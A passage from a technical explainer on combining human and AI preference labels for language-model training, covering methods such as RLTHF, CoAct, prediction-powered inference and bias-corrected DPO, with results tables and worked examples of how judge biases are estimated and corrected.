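|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The gain in accuracy from human labels depends heavily on how they enter the training data. In another test on Anthropic's data, which began with GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% when the human labels were repeated and doubtful pairs were left out. Without those two steps, the same amount of human labelling raised it only to 75.8%.

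However, a reward model had changed some of the "human" labels. The researchers fitted it to the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which were 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then treated the revised labels as the truth in every test. They did this to remove annotators' mistakes, and a policy trained on the revised Anthropic labels did win more often than one trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0%). But the revision also removes real preferences that a reward model can't predict, which makes it easier for another reward model to reach 90%. RLTHF would probably score lower against the original labels.

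The method is also weak against consistent errors. If GPT-4o regularly favours long answers, the reward model learns to favour them too. Wrong labels for long answers then rise to the top of the list, while correct labels for short answers may sink to the bottom, where the program reverses them. People check only a few pairs from the top, fewer than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most about 160 of Anthropic's pairs. These checks could expose a badly written prompt, but probably not a bias confined to a few subjects.

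### Using repeated answers to choose what to label

In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) look for doubtful labels without a reward model. The policy solves each problem eight times, and a program counts how often each final answer appears. A response with the most common answer becomes the chosen one, and a response with the rarest becomes the rejected one. The program can accept the label if enough answers agree, and a threshold of about half worked best. The least consistent pairs go to a trusted labeller, called the oracle, which labels 300 pairs per round.

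Most of the responses can still agree on a wrong answer. Suppose six of the eight responses give 42 and two give 40, but the right answer is 40. The program would then choose a wrong response with high confidence. To catch such cases, CoAct compares the policy's internal representation of each problem with those of problems whose labels the oracle has already confirmed. It sends the least similar ones to the oracle even if their answers agree. In the fourth round, 83% to 87% of the pairs flagged this way were wrong, depending on the dataset.

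After four rounds of CoAct, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% for the best rival selection rule and 34.6% for random selection. CoAct's lead over the best rival came from the automatic labels and the new problems written by the policy. With only the oracle's labels, CoAct reached 36.4%. Adding the accepted automatic labels raised accuracy to 41.2%, and adding the new problems raised it to 43.6%.

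The oracle was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, so these results are weak evidence about human annotators. Counting matching answers also works only for problems with a definite answer. For chat, a developer could run a judge several times and send pairs with mixed verdicts to people. This would miss consistent errors, because a judge can give the same biased verdict almost every time, as Qwen3 8B did in Norman and colleagues' tests.

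### Dividing the work between people and AI

The simplest way to divide the labelling is by subject, as in Constitutional AI, where people labelled helpfulness and a language model labelled harmlessness. A finer division is to give each case to whichever labeller is likely to be better at it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with real people at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine checked each sentence 50 times, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. Separate high-quality human ratings served as the correct answers.

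The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of ordinary human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain follows from

gain = share sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on that share)

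which is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. Each sentence had 5.5 human ratings on average, so roughly 1,500 ratings produced about 30 more correct labels. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences, which slightly flatters the result.

Sending people the cases an AI is unsure about helps only if they don't find those cases just as hard. The AI's confidence must also be a good guide to its accuracy, because people never see the errors it makes confidently.

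Giving the human raters search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, but the benefit of the evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice. When they also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. A developer checking an automatic labeller should therefore hide its verdict from the annotators, or the agreement rate may come out too high.

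Researchers can also use human labels to guide a judge instead of overruling it. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues looked for human-labelled pairs that their current reward model got wrong, then retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each mistake. A group of LLM judges labelled these, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs. The resulting reward model then helped select and label millions more without further human work, so any bias that remained after the eight rounds could affect those later labels too.

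### Subtracting a bias from an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer response. A judge labels 50,000 pairs. People and the judge both label another 800 pairs drawn at random from the same source.

| Pairs | Judge picks the longer | People pick the longer |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 62% | Unknown |
| 800 | 61% | 50% |

On the 800 pairs, the judge picks the longer response 11 points more often than people do. Subtracting 11 from 62 gives a corrected estimate of 51%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes as

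corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's label − human label)

where the second average covers only the human-labelled pairs.

The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate is barely more precise here than the human labels alone. If the judge and the people disagree on 25% of the 800 pairs, its margin of error is 3.4 points, compared with 3.5. The developer can lower the margin to 3.0 points by starting from the people's 50% and adding only about half of the 1-point difference between the judge's two averages. This gives the same precision as having people label about 1,080 pairs. Labelling another million pairs with the judge would hardly reduce the margin further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 800 human labels.

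The human-labelled pairs must also be a random sample. In Jain and colleagues' study, checking only the 280 doubtful sentences would have put the AI rater's accuracy at 60.5% instead of 87.7%. Labels that people provide to correct likely errors therefore can't also be used as a simple audit. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on this kind of correction for AI evaluation assumes that earlier results didn't affect which cases people labelled, although newer methods can account for such effects.

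### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO:

corrected loss = average loss with automatic labels − average of w × (loss with the automatic label − loss with the human label)

The second average again covers only the human-labelled pairs. If a judge favours long answers, its labels make the loss too low for a policy that writes long answers. The human-labelled pairs show how much too low the loss is, and the correction adds that amount back.

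The weight w is needed when the human-labelled and automatically labelled responses come from different models. It measures how much more likely a human-labelled pair would be under the model that wrote the automatically labelled responses than under the model that wrote the pair. If the same model wrote both sets, w is 1.

The theory assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy can represent the best solution, that the two sources of responses overlap, and that the human-labelled comparisons are independent. Under these conditions, the part of the error bound due to scarce human labels is proportional to √(d / n), where d is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. Reducing disagreement from 40% to 10% therefore shrinks this part as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

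In most of the experiments, the researchers reversed 40% of a dataset's labels at random to imitate an automatic labeller, then restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. In the last row of the table, Qwen3 1.7B supplied the automatic labels and the larger Qwen3 30B stood in for people. The figures are win rates against the starting model for the sentiment policies and against reference responses for the others. Where the researchers tested two sampling temperatures, the table shows results for the lower one.

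| Task | Ordinary DPO, mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO, all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On summaries and dialogue with randomly reversed labels, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and correct labels. With the weak model's real errors, it closed 60%. The second result is more relevant because random reversals don't favour any kind of answer.

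The researchers didn't report results for a policy trained on the correct 20% alone. When 40% of labels are randomly wrong, each label carries about 4% as much information as a correct one, so the other 80% of the pairs add about as much information as correct labels on another 3% of the pairs. Much of the improvement may come from giving the noisy labels less influence, which a developer could do without estimating a bias.

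### Correcting only part of the bias

With very few human labels, the estimated bias can itself be far off. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of the correction. When automatic labels are plentiful, the best share is

a = B² / (B² + S / n)

where B is the labeller's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S measures the variation that the automatic labels can't explain. In the example about longer responses, where the bias is 11 points, the developer should apply 98% of the correction with 800 human labels but only 77% with 50. If the bias were 1 point, 30% would be best even with 800. The developer doesn't know B and has to estimate it during training.

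Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on a public preference dataset, keeping the original labels for 5% of the pairs and using another model's labels for the rest. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Automatic labeller's agreement with the original labels | Original labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
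| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction did worse than ignoring the automatic ones once agreement fell to 66%. The ranking of the methods is clear, but the exact gains are doubtful. The labeller in the last row was an untrained model that agreed with the original labels no more often than chance, yet its labels appear to add 5 points. Variation between training runs, or some side effect of the method, may explain part of the improvement in every row.

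### When the policy changes

As training changes the policy's responses, the old human labels say less about the labeller's current errors.

One remedy gives more weight to old pairs that resemble the policy's new responses. Xia and colleagues do this in a second method, DIPO, which generates new responses throughout training and doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. But each weight is a product over all the tokens in a response. If the new policy makes each token of a 300-token response just 2% more likely, the response becomes about 380 times as likely, and a handful of human labels can dominate the correction. Xia and colleagues cap the weights to prevent this, but the cap can reintroduce some of the bias. On summaries, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons, compared with 66.2% for the same kind of training without the correction. An uncorrected method that used a fixed set of pairs won 73.1%.

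The other remedy is to label new responses as training proceeds. Frankel and colleagues did this for school mathematics, where a program could check the answers at every step. With human labelers, it would mean paying for new labels throughout training.

### When the annotators don't represent the users

All these methods treat the human labels as the standard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that research on preference data usually assumes one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If the annotators differ from the users, a correction moves the policy towards the annotators' tastes, and collecting more labels from the same people makes the wrong estimate more precise.

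Suppose 70% of programmers prefer short answers, but only 40% of other people do. If programmers make up 80% of the annotators but only 20% of the users, 64% of the human labels will favour short answers, even though only 46% of users prefer them. A developer who records which group each annotator belongs to can reweight the labels to match the users, provided that each group has supplied enough labels.
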